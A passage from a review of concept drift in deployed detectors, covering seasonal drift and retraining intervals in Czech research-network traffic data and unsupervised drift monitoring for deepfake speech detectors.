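*CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an operator's own account. Two of its four authors work for CESNET, which runs the Czech research and education network. About half a million people use the network each day, and the record covers 995 days up to June 2026. It contains traffic volumes and similar measurements for 278,466 addresses, but no attack labels. The operators removed simple scans, in which someone probes many machines for open services, because the scans would otherwise have dominated the data.

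Drift was normal on this network. Among 3,541 series with enough data, 83 percent had a significantly different distribution of daily connections in the second year than in the first. Their average data volume fell by 13 percent, even though traffic on the network as a whole was growing by about 5 percent a year. During the summer break, traffic fell below half its term-time level at a third of institutions but stayed level or increased at another third, so a single reference for the whole network would describe neither group.

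For nearly all institutions, the yearly cycle was stronger than the weekly one. A detector whose memory covers less than a year therefore has no previous Christmas to compare with the current one. When Koumar and colleagues compared each year with the other years in the record, Christmas and the summer break typically deviated by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, whereas a partial failure of the monitoring equipment deviated by 3.0. The comparison included later years, which a detector in operation would not have.

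A longer history of data helps only if the model can represent the yearly cycle. On one university network, a forecasting model with 40 weeks of data had an error 1.37 times that of a simple baseline forecast. With two years of data, the ratio was 0.87 if the model included a yearly term and 1.39 if it did not.

Forecasts are useful for measuring decay because later traffic counts automatically provide the correct answers. Many anomaly detectors raise an alarm when traffic differs too much from a forecast, so a growing forecast error means more false alarms at the same threshold. Koumar and colleagues trained a model on the first year and left it unchanged for 20 months. Its median error grew from 26 to 124 percent, on a scale that ends at 200. The median error of the same kind of model, retrained every 30 days on the latest year, stayed near 30 percent.

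After about 2.3 months, the unchanged model's error was more than 1.5 times that of the retrained one. Koumar and colleagues therefore recommend retraining every two to three months. They tested only 40 series, all with few gaps, while most addresses on the network are inactive most of the time. Their interval is much longer than the 11 days between retrainings in the study of encrypted connections, so adopting either interval for a different kind of detector would be risky.

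### Monitoring deepfake detectors without labels

If labels never arrive, an operator can at least check whether new items resemble the training data. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, built a monitor that does this for detectors that distinguish genuine recordings from synthetic speech. It measures how far a recording's internal representation is from the genuine and synthetic training examples. The system accepts the detector's classification if the recording is close to only one group, and sends the recording to a person for review if it is close to both or neither.

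The study tested four detectors, trained on either ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5, two standard benchmarks, and added In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table shows the share of recordings the monitor sent to review.

| Trained on | Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | AASIST | 18% | 23% | 76% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | MHFA | 21% | 20% | 58% |
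| ASVspoof 5 | AASIST | 99.7% | 78% | 91% |
| ASVspoof 5 | MHFA | 95% | 81% | 80% |

In every setting, the system automatically accepted fewer than 1 percent of the deepfakes as genuine. For one detector, that was down from 59 percent, but the monitor sent 99.7 percent of that collection to reviewers.

Even on the benchmark that a detector had trained on, the monitor sent between 18 and 81 percent of recordings to review. Some of these were genuine recordings, which also differed from the training examples. The monitor detects unfamiliar recordings, and a new microphone can make a recording as unfamiliar as a new method of forgery can.

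Prokeš and colleagues used the labels supplied with the collections only to evaluate the results. None of the tests followed a live service or ordered recordings by time, so "drift" here means moving from one collection to another. The review rates do not measure how quickly a deployed detector would become outdated.

### Causes and missed attacks

In the Czech record, the operators documented the causes of some changes. In November 2023, Eduroam, a wireless network for universities, changed how it used public addresses, and the number of active addresses jumped. Forty weeks of data were not enough to tell whether the jump would last, but the longer record shows that it did. In May and June 2024, measured traffic fell to about 43 percent of its usual level for two weeks because part of the monitoring equipment had failed. Without the operators' notes, an analyst might have mistaken this drop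 for a change in how people used the network.

Another change has no such explanation. In a part of the network with about 100 active addresses, the number of connections rose roughly tenfold between April and July 2023. A single address caused 99.5 percent of the increase and then disappeared. Koumar and colleagues ruled out a measurement error, but the published data omit the content of the connections and the identity of the address, so outside researchers cannot tell whether it belonged to a research project, a misconfigured machine or an attacker.

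Time-ordered replays also leave out how attackers would respond to the detector. Researchers ran their detectors on Kyoto and trans-Pacific traffic that others had recorded earlier, so the attackers could not have adjusted their attacks to evade those detectors or poison their updates. To look for poisoning in a live system, an operator would have to save each version of the detector with the items it learned from, then check whether particular senders had moved the reference toward something harmful.
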